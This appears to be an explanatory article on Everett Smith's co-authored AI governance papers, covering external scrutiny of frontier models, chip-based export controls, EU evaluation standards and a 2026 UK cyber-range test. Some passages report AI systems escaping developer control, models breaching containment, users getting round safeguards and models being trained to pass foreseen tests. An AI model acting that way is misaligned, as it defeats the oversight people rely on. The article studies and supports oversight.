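# Everett Smith on external scrutiny of frontier AI and hardware-enabled governance

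## Who is Everett Smith, and what has Smith published?

Everett Thornton Smith is an AI policy researcher. Smith's published work, all co-written, is about how people outside an AI company can find out what its most capable models do, and whether a government could build export rules into AI chips so that the hardware itself limits how a buyer can use it. Smith has worked on these problems at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research organisation that grew out of the University of Oxford, and at RAND, a large nonpartisan American institute for policy research. Little about Smith is public beyond a handful of author lines, one informative footnote and some catalogue entries.

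### Career

Smith's documented career starts in November 2023 with *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith et al., 2023), which sets out six requirements for outside checks on the most capable language models. Smith is the second of ten authors, and GovAI is Smith's only affiliation on the paper.

Two months later, on January 18, 2024, RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, an 81-page working paper on chips that could enforce limits on their own use. Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* includes a copy of RAND's catalogue entry, which lists Smith as the third of seven authors. The entry gives no job titles, so it shows that Smith contributed to a RAND project but not what position Smith held.

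A footnote in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, November 2024) lists Smith, Patricia Paskov and Lukas Berglund as Technology and Security Policy fellows at RAND. The paper proposed an EU expert body to write standards for testing AI models. RAND has since opened a Center on AI, Security, and Technology, which continues the work of its Technology and Security Policy Center.

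Smith's latest confirmed work is a 2025 piece in the publication list on RAND's profile of Paskov, with Smith as third of three authors. There is no confirmed role for Smith since the fellowship and no confirmed publication from 2026. Smith may still be at RAND or may have left.

GovAI lists its author as "Everett Thornton Smith" and RAND lists "Everett Smith", a name common enough that the match needs some evidence. The best evidence is that ML Anthology, an online index of machine-learning papers, lists the third author of the taskforce paper by Paskov and colleagues as "Smith, Everett Thornton", while the conference's own page for the same poster lists "Everett Smith". Lisa Soder also co-wrote both the 2023 GovAI paper and the 2024 RAND paper, and the later paper cites the earlier one. This is enough to treat the two names as one person.

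*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, July 2024) is probably by the same Smith, but no document proves it, so the paper is not on the confirmed list below. It examined whether the US federal government could detect and respond to a sudden national security threat from AI, which fits Smith's field. The reference list also includes another 2024 paper, on learning about AI risks through interviews, whose five authors include Berglund and a "Smith, E.", and Berglund was Smith's co-author at RAND a few months later. The main reason for doubt is that *AI Emergency Preparedness* lists its second of four authors as "Everett Smith, Independent", although it appeared between two of Smith's RAND papers. Smith may have changed contracts or written it outside the job.

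If the paper is Smith's, it somewhat broadens the range of Smith's published work. It examines three scenarios: an AI system that speeds up AI research until its developer loses control of it, a foreign state that steals a powerful model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves), and a publicly released model whose users get round its safeguards to develop a biological weapon. For each, the paper considers how the government would notice, what the government could do, and where the gaps are. To keep officials close to the companies, it recommends regular interviews, monthly for instance, with researchers at the top three to five developers, and auditors based inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. It also recommends a hotline whose staff could recognise an AI emergency, a dedicated preparedness office, and regular drills.

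Wasil and colleagues presented their scenarios as plausible stories and declined to assign them probabilities. They count this as a strength because a government can prepare without first settling how likely each threat is. That seems right for cheap measures like a hotline, but it is less convincing for expensive ones, because an official choosing between those and, say, pandemic stockpiles needs some idea of the odds.

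### Confirmed publications

Four publications are securely Smith's.

| Date | Publication | Venue | Smith's place | Co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* | Workshop on Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research, NeurIPS 2023 | 2nd of 10 | Markus Anderljung, Joe O'Brien, Lisa Soder, Benjamin Bucknall, Emma Bluemke, Jonas Schuett, Robert Trager, Lacey Strahm, Rumman Chowdhury |
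| January 2024 | *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* | RAND working paper | 3rd of 7 | Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales, Lennart Heim, Prateek Puri, Michael J. D. Vermeer, Zev Winkelman |
| November 2024 | *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* | RAND working paper; Regulatable ML workshop, NeurIPS 2024 | 3rd of 4 | Patricia Paskov, Lukas Berglund, Lisa Soder |
| 2025 | *Toward Best Practices for AI Evaluation and Governance* | RAND | 3rd of 3 | Patricia Paskov, Lisa Soder |

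NeurIPS is one of the main academic conferences on machine learning, and its workshops are smaller events attached to it. The 2023 paper sets out what outside examiners need to check an AI model meaningfully. The January 2024 paper introduces two mechanisms that could limit how buyers use American-designed chips, then covers how an attacker might defeat them. The November 2024 paper proposes the EU task force. The 2025 piece's subtitle describes it as a proposal for an EU task force on the same standards, so it looks like a later version of the same idea.

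These are early-stage policy papers. Workshops usually review submissions more lightly than the main conference does, and RAND uses working papers to share early insights and collect informal comments. The November 2024 paper had not completed formal peer review when it was published. The venues are therefore weak evidence for or against the proposals, whose soundness depends on their arguments.

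Happenstance's *Everett Thornton Smith*, an automatically generated profile, wrongly includes *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* among Smith's writings. That paper, by Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), catalogued unsolved technical problems that stand in the way of governing AI. Smith is not among its 33 authors. The mistake is understandable, because the author list includes four of Smith's co-authors from the 2023 paper and Lennart Heim from the RAND chip paper. Smith's full name also appears in the references, where Reuel and colleagues cite the 2023 paper. The same profile correctly credits Smith with the 2025 RAND piece.

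### What joint papers reveal about one author

Smith is not the first author of any of the four papers. In policy research, the first author has usually led the work, but the meaning of the order after that varies by team. Being listed second of ten might reflect a large share of the drafting or something else. The author lists don't show who did what, so they can't be used to attribute a particular sentence or recommendation to Smith.

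Someone who signs a short proposal presumably accepts its central claim. This inference is less reliable for long papers with many authors. Reuel and colleagues, for example, noted that authorship "does not entail endorsement of all aspects of the paper", except for the two lead authors. Smith's papers have fewer authors and narrower arguments, so the inference is safer, but only for each paper's main thesis.

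Repeated work on a topic with different teams is better evidence of Smith's own interests. Three of the four publications concern tests of AI models by people other than the developer, or the standards for such tests. These three come from two institutions and have two first authors, which suggests that Smith has a sustained interest in outside checks on AI companies. The publications don't show that Smith favours any particular EU institution over the alternatives or wants chip controls immediately. The chip paper is a single work with six co-authors, and a researcher can explore how a mechanism would work without wanting a government to adopt it.

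Smith has no confirmed solo essay, testimony or interview. Public discussion tends to credit the ideas to RAND rather than to individuals. For example, a Tech Policy Press commentary on the EU's influence over AI credits the taskforce proposal to "researchers at RAND" without naming them.

### Export controls and the two chip categories

An export control is a rule that requires a seller to get a government licence before sending listed goods abroad. The licensing decision can depend on the destination, the buyer and the intended use. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security maintains the main list for goods with civilian uses. According to *The Commerce Control List* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the list covers commodities, software and technology, but not items that another agency alone controls for export.

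Each entry on the list has a five-character code. The first digit gives the broad category, with 3 for electronics and 4 for computers. Entry 3A090 covers advanced chips of the kind AI companies use to train and run large models. Entry 4A090 covers computers that contain such chips. Without the second entry, an exporter could avoid the controls by installing a controlled chip in a server and selling the server.

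Both codes appear in the subtitle of the RAND chip paper, which is about "technical solutions to exempt items" that would otherwise fall under them. So the paper is partly about how a chip that enforces its own limits might, in exchange, be allowed to go to buyers who could not easily get an ordinary one.

### Frontier models, evaluations and red-teaming

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change as the technology improves. Anderljung and colleagues could call GPT-4 a recent frontier model in 2023, but it no longer is one. They wrote about large language models in particular, which learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in reply. European law uses a broader term, general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, which is why "GPAI" appears in the taskforce paper's title.

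An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Paskov and colleagues list three common types. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A human uplift study measures how much better people perform a task with the model's help. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model behave badly to find its faults. They also distinguish capability, which is how the model could behave in the real world, from alignment, which is how it would behave. A model might be able to explain how to break into a computer network but refuse when asked. Testing only whether it refuses shows little about what happens once a user gets around the refusals.

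People classify these terms differently. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) warns that people often use auditing, red-teaming and evaluation interchangeably, which could make the words lose their meaning. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, describes red-teaming as adversarial probing for vulnerabilities and excludes it from a best-practice document on other kinds of testing. Paskov and colleagues count it as one kind of evaluation. A law that requires "evaluation" is weaker if a company can satisfy it with a benchmark score, without ever letting anyone attack the model.

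Anyone can run some tests on a publicly available model, but its developer also has the training data, the results of its own tests, earlier versions of the model, and often a version without the safeguards customers encounter. An outsider with an ordinary account sees only the finished product and whatever the company publishes. Anderljung and colleagues argue that this makes AI governance partly an information problem, because users, civil society and lawmakers cannot make good decisions about systems they know only through the seller.

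They say outsiders need to know what a model is capable of, whether it reliably does what its developers and users intend, and what effects it has on the world. They give two reasons not to rely on the developer for the answers. The developer might hide what it knows. They cite tobacco companies, which concealed evidence of harm for about fifty years. Or the developer might not know the answers, because it has reasons not to look too hard and because a model can behave in so many ways that no single team will find every flaw.

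The tobacco comparison fits the first reason much better than the second. Cigarette companies had the data and withheld it, but AI developers often don't know what their own products can do. Anderljung and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper that users discovered many past capabilities only after release, by wording requests differently or connecting the model to other software. Developers may also have no great advantage in learning about the third kind of information, effects on the world. Studying how AI-generated disinformation spreads, for example, requires data from social media companies. Forcing developers to hand over their files would therefore solve only part of the problem, because someone would still have to look for what the developers hadn't found.

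## What does outside scrutiny of a frontier model need in order to work?

Anderljung and colleagues use the term "external scrutiny" for any examination of an AI system by people its developer does not employ. It can be an audit, an evaluation, red-teaming or academic research, and the examiners can come from government, universities, nonprofits or other companies.

They argue that users, civil society and lawmakers should have some influence over whether a company trains or releases a frontier model, because these decisions affect far more people than the company's own staff. To use that influence well, these groups need reliable information. Developers may hide or miss important facts about their models, so outsiders have to check their claims and also look for new faults. The authors say good information is far from sufficient for good governance but is "close to a necessary condition".

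According to the paper, outside scrutiny can fail, and a failed check can leave everyone feeling safer than they should. The authors therefore set six requirements, whose initials spell ASPIRE: access, searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise.

### Access

Examiners need much more than an ordinary user's account, and an appendix to the paper lists nine kinds of access.

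| Kind of access | Why examiners need it |
|---|---|
| Automated sampling: sending prompts in bulk, adjusting how the model picks its words, and seeing the probability of each candidate word | Serious tests need many answers, the way of picking words changes the behaviour, and standard performance measures use the probabilities |
| Fine-tuning: training the model further on chosen examples | It can bring out abilities and tendencies that prompts alone miss |
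| The base model, without safety training | It shows what users could do if they ever disabled the safeguards |
| Model families and previous versions | Comparing small and large relatives helps predict what future models can do, and developers often withdraw old models |
| Model internals: the calculations inside the model as it produces an answer | They may explain why a model behaves as it does, though the methods were in their infancy in 2023 |
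| Training data, or at least its sources and how the developer cleaned it | It helps examiners predict dangerous capabilities and failures |
| Every part of the deployed system, including smaller models and attached tools | Customers use the whole system, which may behave differently from the core model |
| Third-party data on the system's impact | The developer's records leave out much of what happens after release |
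| Model information, such as the training method, computing power used and internal test results | Examiners need this background to interpret what they find |

For details, the ASPIRE paper refers readers to Bucknall and Trager's *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023). They reviewed published safety research and interviewed twelve researchers about the access they needed. They also co-wrote the ASPIRE paper, so the two works do not independently support each other.

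The interviews suggest that some kinds of access are more urgent than others. Sampling was enough for many evaluations at the time because they only tested behaviour. Explaining that behaviour required more than sampling. In one case, an author published an explanation of a model's odd outputs that assumed the developer had trained it with human feedback. Credible sources later told the author that the developer had not, which invalidated the explanation. Bucknall and Trager left model internals out of the research interface they recommended because that access is sensitive and the methods that use it are immature.

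Anderljung and colleagues recommend that policymakers require developers to give qualified outsiders sufficient and secure access, with accreditation or vetting to decide who qualifies. They also recommend a research API, which would let researchers' own software query a model. A third party could run the API.

More access also creates more ways for a model to leak. A thief might copy the weights, and even details of the model's size or training could help someone malicious build a similar one. The paper proposes structured access, an idea from Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022). The developer normally keeps the model on a server and lets people use it remotely. Some controls govern use, such as vetting who may log in and for what purpose. Others stop users from modifying or copying the model to get around those limits. The developer can also withdraw a capability that turns out to be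 dangerous, which is much harder once people have their own copies.

This reduces the risk of leaks but does not remove it. Bucknall and Trager note that people can cheaply train an imitation on a stronger model's outputs, and that someone with comprehensive access to a model's internal activity can roughly reconstruct its weights. They suggest tiered access, with the most sensitive tier reserved for the most trusted researchers. *Beyond Release* (2025) warns that choosing researchers by priority areas of expertise may exclude useful work that nobody foresaw. Reuel and colleagues list balancing access against the risk of theft or misuse as an open problem, and RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, was still consulting specialists about the risks early that year.

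A less obvious drawback is that a developer who runs the interface can see what examiners ask and can cut them off. Shevlane treats monitoring and revocation as safety features, and they do protect against malicious users, but they also give the developer control over critics. The developer could even learn which tests are coming and train the model to pass them. Shevlane does say that governments could regulate access decisions or that other bodies could make them. Some arrangement like that seems close to essential for external scrutiny, and Anderljung and colleagues could have been firmer about it than "could be managed by a third party".

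### Searching attitude

Benchmarks are easy to standardise and often informative, but they are easier to game than an open-ended search. The paper's example is Volkswagen, which used software to make its cars meet emissions limits only during regulators' tests. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* explains that the software detected a test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Regulators uncovered the software only after researchers at West Virginia University, working with a nongovernmental organisation, raised questions about the emissions.

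Anderljung and colleagues conclude that examiners should act more like scientists than auditors. Examiners should try to "break" a model by getting it to misbehave, and "stretch" it to find the upper limit of what it can do. An examiner who fears a lawsuit will stick to a checklist, so Anderljung and colleagues recommend safe harbours, which are legal protections for good-faith research. They also recommend having several teams compete to find flaws and paying more to those that succeed. Official standards would define what to look for, such as a particular dangerous capability, and let examiners choose the method.

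It is hard to know when an open-ended search is finished, or whether it was done well. If a team finds nothing, the model may be safe or the team may have lacked imagination. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) drew lessons for AI from audits in other industries, and they favour precise questions because vague inspections produce results that are hard to act on. They would ask whether an advertising platform violates particular provisions of the US Fair Housing Act, rather than whether it is biased. Fixing the objective but not the method would partly meet the recommendations of both papers. This works for dangers that someone can name in advance, like help with biological weapons, but much of the reason for searching is to find unknown dangers. Rewards for discoveries should help with those, though they may also steer teams towards the flaws that are quickest to find.

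### Proportionality to the risks

Riskier models should face more scrutiny. The signs of risk include how capable a model is, how new its design is, how easily it could be misused, where it will be used and how many people it will affect. Nobody knows a model's exact capabilities before testing it, so regulators would start with a prediction based on earlier models and adjust it as results came in. The paper suggests a classification like biosafety levels, which set stricter precautions for laboratories that handle more dangerous organisms.

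Their example of proportionality is aviation, where a change to an existing aircraft gets less scrutiny than a new design. The example is awkward because they also cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a failure, and it was a change to an existing aircraft. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes it as the twelfth derivative of a design from the 1960s. But it had new software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and faulty sensor readings triggered that software before two crashes that killed 346 people. Grading scrutiny by novelty therefore depends on someone judging correctly what is new. An AI developer knows most about what is new in its model, and has a motive to present a new model as a minor update.

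### Independence

Anderljung and colleagues take this requirement largely from Raji and colleagues. A developer must give up some control over four decisions:

- **Selection and pay.** A developer that picks and pays its examiners can reward friendly ones.
- **Scope and methods.** A developer that sets the questions can put the awkward ones off limits.
- **Access.** Whoever grants access can effectively veto any examination.
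- **What happens to the results.** A developer that can stop examiners from reporting a finding can stop anyone from acting on it.

The best evidence concerns who pays the auditor. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool instead of by the firm they were auditing. They also cite research showing that car owners who can choose their inspector choose lenient ones. Their evidence on AI comes from individual cases rather than trials. The hiring software company Pymetrics helped frame the questions for its own audit. HireVue, another hiring company, made people sign a nondisclosure agreement before they could read its audit results.

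The dangers of a frontier model are harder to measure than pollution or car emissions. A biased AI examiner who didn't look very hard might therefore never be caught, whereas a second measurement can expose a biased environmental auditor. The case for independence is probably stronger for AI than the evidence from those fields suggests.

The paper recommends standards of independence that cover all four decisions and oversight bodies that enforce rules on conflicts of interest. It also recommends standard contracts, partly to keep companies from imposing unreasonable nondisclosure agreements.

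### Resources

Examiners need time, money and computing power. The paper's most specific recommendation is at least six months of external scrutiny or red-teaming before current frontier models are deployed, and longer as the risks grow. The authors note that GPT-4 had six months of evaluations before release and that new drugs and aircraft can take several years. They don't base the number on how long particular tests take, so it is best read as a rough minimum. They also don't say whether an updated model would need another six months, which matters a great deal to a company that releases updates often.

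They use the 737 MAX as a warning against haste. The House committee found that competition with Airbus put Boeing under heavy pressure to keep the aircraft on schedule. But the committee's press release, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), also describes problems that more time might not have fixed. Boeing withheld a simulator test in which its pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the new software, when federal guidelines assume four. Boeing employees whom the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorised to work on its behalf failed to alert the agency to possible safety issues. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, so it is not neutral, but by its account the certification lacked access and independence as well as time.

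Developer funding can conflict with examiners' independence. The ASPIRE framework calls for developers to provide enough funding and computing power, for example as credits for using the model, and for examiners' pay to be high enough to attract top experts. It does not explain how a company can pay its examiners without gaining influence over them. Raji and colleagues suggest a central fund, or letting a regulator choose the auditor, and either would fit the framework well. Computing power is harder to pool. Under structured access, the model may run only on servers the developer controls, so the developer has to provide it. A rule that fixed the amount in advance would at least stop the developer from giving critics less.

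### Expertise

No single team knows enough to examine a general-purpose model, so the paper calls for specialists as well as people from many disciplines, cultures and language groups. Someone assessing biological risks, for instance, needs to understand what harm different pathogens can cause, and that expertise may exist only in a few government bodies. The paper recommends that governments lend such experts, especially for national security questions, and fund programmes that train evaluators outside the AI companies.

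Expertise can also conflict with independence. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, which found that auditors were more lenient with organisations they had inspected before. Auditors learn how a firm works by returning to it, so rotating them protects independence but loses some of that knowledge. The evidence on whether rotation helps is mixed.

### How Enron's checks failed

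Anderljung and colleagues use Enron to show that scrutiny can exist and still fail, citing Healy and Palepu's *The Fall of Enron* (2003). The American energy company had an outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, and a board committee with audit duties, but it still overstated its profits by $1.5 billion before collapsing in 2001.

Independence was the clearest failure in Andersen's auditing of Enron. About half of the roughly $50 million that Andersen earned from Enron in 2000 came from consulting, according to FindLaw's *The Enron Collapse and Auditor Independence*, so a harsh audit would have put its consulting income at risk as well. The standards were also formulaic. At a U.S. Senate hearing in May 2002, Senator Carl Levin cited a court's view that following accounting rules does not settle whether a company's statements are fair overall, and said that Enron's were not. Auditors with a searching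 attitude are supposed to catch unfair statements like these.

Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002), who investigated the collapse for Enron's board, found failures of access and proportionality. The board never received important information. It recognised that deals between Enron and its own chief financial officer needed extra attention, and it expanded the audit committee's duty to review them, but the committee's reviews were cursory. Anderljung and colleagues add that the people overseeing the auditor lacked expertise and resources, so all six requirements are at least partly relevant to the case.

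A known disaster is easy to fit to a list like this, and the fit does not show which failure mattered most. Scholars also disagree about what kind of failure Enron was. Coffee, in *Understanding Enron*, treats it as a model case of "gatekeeper failure", in which investors relied on professionals who should have caught the problem. Deakin and Konzelmann (2003), in *Learning from Enron*, argue that people have misunderstood it as a failure of monitoring. If they are right, better auditors were not the main remedy. Enron is still good evidence for the paper's narrower point that having an auditor does not mean anyone has looked properly.

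### Scrutiny before, during and after release

Anderljung and colleagues want external scrutiny throughout a model's life. Before and during training, examiners would study smaller models and the training data to predict the new model's capabilities, then test it regularly as training proceeds. The results would inform decisions about whether to continue training and how well to protect the weights, since someone could steal a dangerous model before its release. Examiners would also check whether developers keep their public commitments, such as policies on when a model would be too dangerous to develop further without better safeguards.

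Before deployment, outside testers would try what a malicious user might, including getting help with biological weapons, and stress-test the safeguards. The company would use their findings to help decide whether and how to release the model, and what to tell the businesses that build on it.

After deployment, outside reviewers would watch for new capabilities and for effects on society. A model that looked harmless at release may prove dangerous years later, once users have discovered more of what it can do. If the model is available only through an API, the developer can respond by tightening safeguards, restricting access or recalling it. Developers cannot recall copies of published weights, so checks before release matter much more for those models.

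### Limits the authors acknowledge

The authors describe ASPIRE as a high-level design tool. They chose recommendations that seemed beneficial in many situations over more concrete ones, and they say the detailed decisions that remain depend on the political context. This makes the framework hard to disagree with and hard to test. Two governments could both claim to follow it even if one let developers choose their examiners from an approved list and the other assigned examiners to them.

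They also acknowledge that even well-designed scrutiny is unlikely to find every important risk, and that people may trust the results too much. After the 737 MAX crashes, for example, Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the plane's certification had complied with the regulations.

Finally, findings help only if they change decisions, which may require regulators and the public to have more power over developers than they had in 2023. Career officials at the FAA documented cases in which their managers overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's request. The experts had already examined the issues, and none of the six requirements would have made the managers act on their findings.

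## Who should set standards for outside scrutiny, and how much of it exists now?

The ASPIRE framework covers what outside examiners need, but it gives no way to tell a good evaluation from a bad one. Paskov and colleagues, including Smith, addressed this problem in a November 2024 paper. The EU had recently passed its AI Act, which obliges companies to evaluate any general-purpose AI model that poses "systemic risk", a legal category meant for the most capable models. But there were no agreed standards for these evaluations. The paper sets out four aims for evaluations and proposes an EU taskforce to turn them into standards.

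### Four aims for evaluations

An evaluation has internal validity if its result is true in the test setting and does not come from a flaw in the method. Many evaluations lack it. Rewording a question can change a model's score, and even with the same wording, one researcher got noisy results across ten runs of GPQA, a benchmark of hard science questions. Standards could require large enough samples and evidence that the test questions were not in the model's training data.

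External validity is how well a test result predicts what the model will do outside the test. Meta checked the safety of Llama 3 by testing whether it complied with harmful requests. But users could cheaply remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it, so its refusals were poor evidence of how dangerous the model was. Standards could require evaluators to try hard to bring out a model's abilities, and to report who did the red-teaming and how long they had.

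Reproducibility means that another team using the same data, code and conditions gets consistent results. Paskov and colleagues say the field had given reproducibility little attention, and suggest that evaluators securely share their test data, code and settings.

An evaluation is portable if different organisations can run it on their own equipment without rebuilding it. Portability matters in the EU because the AI Act lets three parties test a model: the provider, the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that oversees GPAI models) and independent experts acting for the AI Office. Some shared tools existed in 2024, such as Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), but they were only a starting point.

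These aims can conflict. Sharing test questions helps others repeat a test, but if the questions leak into training data, later results lose internal validity. Reproducibility is also hard to achieve in the open-ended search that ASPIRE calls for. A red-teamer can record a flaw so that others can trigger it, but nobody can repeat the weeks of improvising that led to it. The paper allows evaluators to skip reproducibility if they justify doing so, and red-teamers would often need that exception.

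### The proposed taskforce

The taskforce would be a vetted group of independent researchers inside one of two bodies that the AI Act provides for, the scientific panel or the advisory forum. The panel's experts help the AI Office enforce the GPAI rules and must be independent of industry. The forum gives the Commission technical advice, can set up sub-groups and admits industry experts. It also offers a route to global standards, because it has a permanent member from CEN, a European standards organisation with close ties to its international counterpart, ISO. The proposal leaves open which body to use. The panel looks like the better choice, because the taskforce would judge companies' tests and those companies' staff could sit on the forum.

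The taskforce would help maintain a list of systemic risks, with examples of experiments that would show each risk was present. It would also publish evaluation standards and update them regularly, perhaps every twelve months. It would approve and review third-party evaluators, set rules for their conduct, and audit evaluations carried out by providers, outsiders and the AI Office. The model for its rules on conduct is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee auditors.

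That last set of duties creates conflicts of interest that the paper does not resolve. A taskforce inside the panel would audit the office that the panel assists. Its members could also come from third-party evaluation firms, so they might approve their employers or their employers' competitors.

Model providers would commit to giving the taskforce detailed records, including the model's answers on benchmarks, how testers tried to bring out its abilities, and how many hours they spent. They would also provide access similar to what ASPIRE calls for. To protect trade secrets, examiners could work through structured access or in a secure room on the company's premises.

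Paskov and colleagues acknowledge that the taskforce could fail. It might not match industry salaries, and consensus rules and conflict-of-interest checks could make it too slow to keep up with the technology. It could also do harm if extra paperwork deters new evaluators from joining a field that is short of talent or stops existing ones from trying new methods, or if the existence of standards convinces people that the risks are under control. The authors also admit that it will be hard to measure whether the standards work. They suggest approaches that could complement or replace the taskforce, such as bounties for people who find flaws and rules that target harmful outcomes rather than test methods.

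### What the EU has done since

The authors hoped that the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act's GPAI rules, would include the providers' commitments. The Commission published the Code in July 2025. According to Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, signatories commit to giving independent external evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to internal components and versions without safeguards where appropriate. But the Code does not define appropriate access, so a provider and an evaluator could disagree about it while both claim to follow the Code.

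On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the GPAI rules. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

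The concern about slow procedure in the taskforce paper was reasonable. The scientific panel got its members only in June 2026, 19 months after the paper. When it met on 23 November, it was still working out the scope of its first work on evaluations, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It had already contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which models breached containment.

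The EU does not appear to have created the taskforce. The closest match is a scoring system for external evaluators that the AI Office is developing. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes the system, which would score evaluators' qualifications and their independence from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The AI Office presented its proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 and published a report on the discussion in October. The system resembles the taskforce's vetting duty, but it does not cover writing test standards or auditing evaluations. There is no clear sign that the idea came from the paper.

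### Has ASPIRE had any influence?

The best evidence is citations, and the known ones come partly from the ASPIRE framework's own authors. Paskov and colleagues cite it twice, once on the benefits of external scrutiny and once on the need for providers to share access and information. Reuel and colleagues, who also include some ASPIRE authors, cite it too.

Some of ASPIRE's authors have remained influential in the field. Hurel and colleagues thank Anderljung, Trager and Chowdhury for contributing to the project behind their May 2026 RUSI report, but the report's chapter on why access matters cites Bucknall and Trager rather than ASPIRE. Anderljung also co-wrote GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper on placing outside evaluators inside AI companies.

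The similarity between ASPIRE and the Code's "access, information, time and resources" is weak evidence that the framework influenced the Code. Raji and colleagues had already argued for better access and independence in 2022, and people who think about audits tend to arrive at the same list. The framework may have shaped policy through its authors' advice, but nobody has clearly shown that it did.

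### Access and independence in practice

Outside testing is now common, but it still depends heavily on what companies allow. Hurel and colleagues based their report on consultations and three workshops in late 2025, which together involved 39 experts, some from frontier AI companies. Google supported the project. The report describes three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators see little beyond the model's answers. Grey-box access adds tools such as fine-tuning, and white-box access includes the weights, training data and internal records.

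The security risks include theft of the model, stolen login details, and access that outlasts the evaluation. The report matches these risks with safeguards. It does not settle how much access is enough, a question that still has no agreed answer. The report cites 2024 research showing that some major companies gave outsiders almost no access to unreleased models.

Hurel and colleagues also discuss a 2025 paper by Homewood and colleagues on third-party compliance reviews, in which an outsider checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. Such reviews can reassure the public and the company's staff, but they can only be as demanding as the framework, which the company writes.

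American rules are looser than the EU's. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models before release under voluntary agreements. The government refocused the center on national security in 2025. As signed in September 2025, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators but does not require them to hire any.

Evaluators have started writing standards for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators, published one called AEF-1 in December 2025, according to *Governance* by Transluce, the nonprofit evaluator that founded and chairs the forum. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard leaves large gaps. Its employment check does not cover recent jobs at the company being evaluated, past consulting or pending job offers. The standard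 requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly bar a competitor's control. It also cannot stop evaluators from softening their findings in the hope of being invited back.

Tighter rules could close most of these gaps, but the last one will remain as long as developers choose their own evaluators. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this by letting the AI Office appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, though the office has so few staff that it could only do this for a few models. Evaluators should probably keep drafting the technical methods, which they know best, while a public body decides who counts as independent and sometimes chooses the evaluator itself.

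### The Zero Energy test

A recent British test shows how well current practice meets the six ASPIRE requirements. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range (a simulated company network for testing hacking ability). Earlier ranges had a weak path planted for models to find, but Zero Energy did not.

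Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

| Requirement | What the public record shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Access | AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off | Whether AISI could study the model's internals or training data |
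| Searching attitude | The models had to find their own way in | How much AISI explored beyond this one goal |
| Proportionality | AISI used its hardest range on models that OpenAI itself rates "Critical" for cyber capability | When other companies' models will face the same test, which AISI expects to run in future |
| Independence | AISI belongs to a government department and built its own test | Whether OpenAI could limit the scope, review the findings before publication or refuse access next time |
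| Resources | AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range | Who paid for the computing, and who decided how long testing lasted |
| Expertise | The security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design | Whether similar specialists examined the models' other risks |

The test is strongest on expertise and on access for this purpose, but AISI's independence is harder to judge. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) identifies the institute as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so OpenAI does not control it. But AISI's results supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating, which shows much less about its independence than a case in which it contradicted a developer would.

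The taskforce paper's four aims also help in judging this result. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, which weakens internal validity. The network had no active defenders, so the result might not hold for a company whose security team is watching. Even so, success in every completed run is strong evidence that both models can break into a well-secured network without human help.

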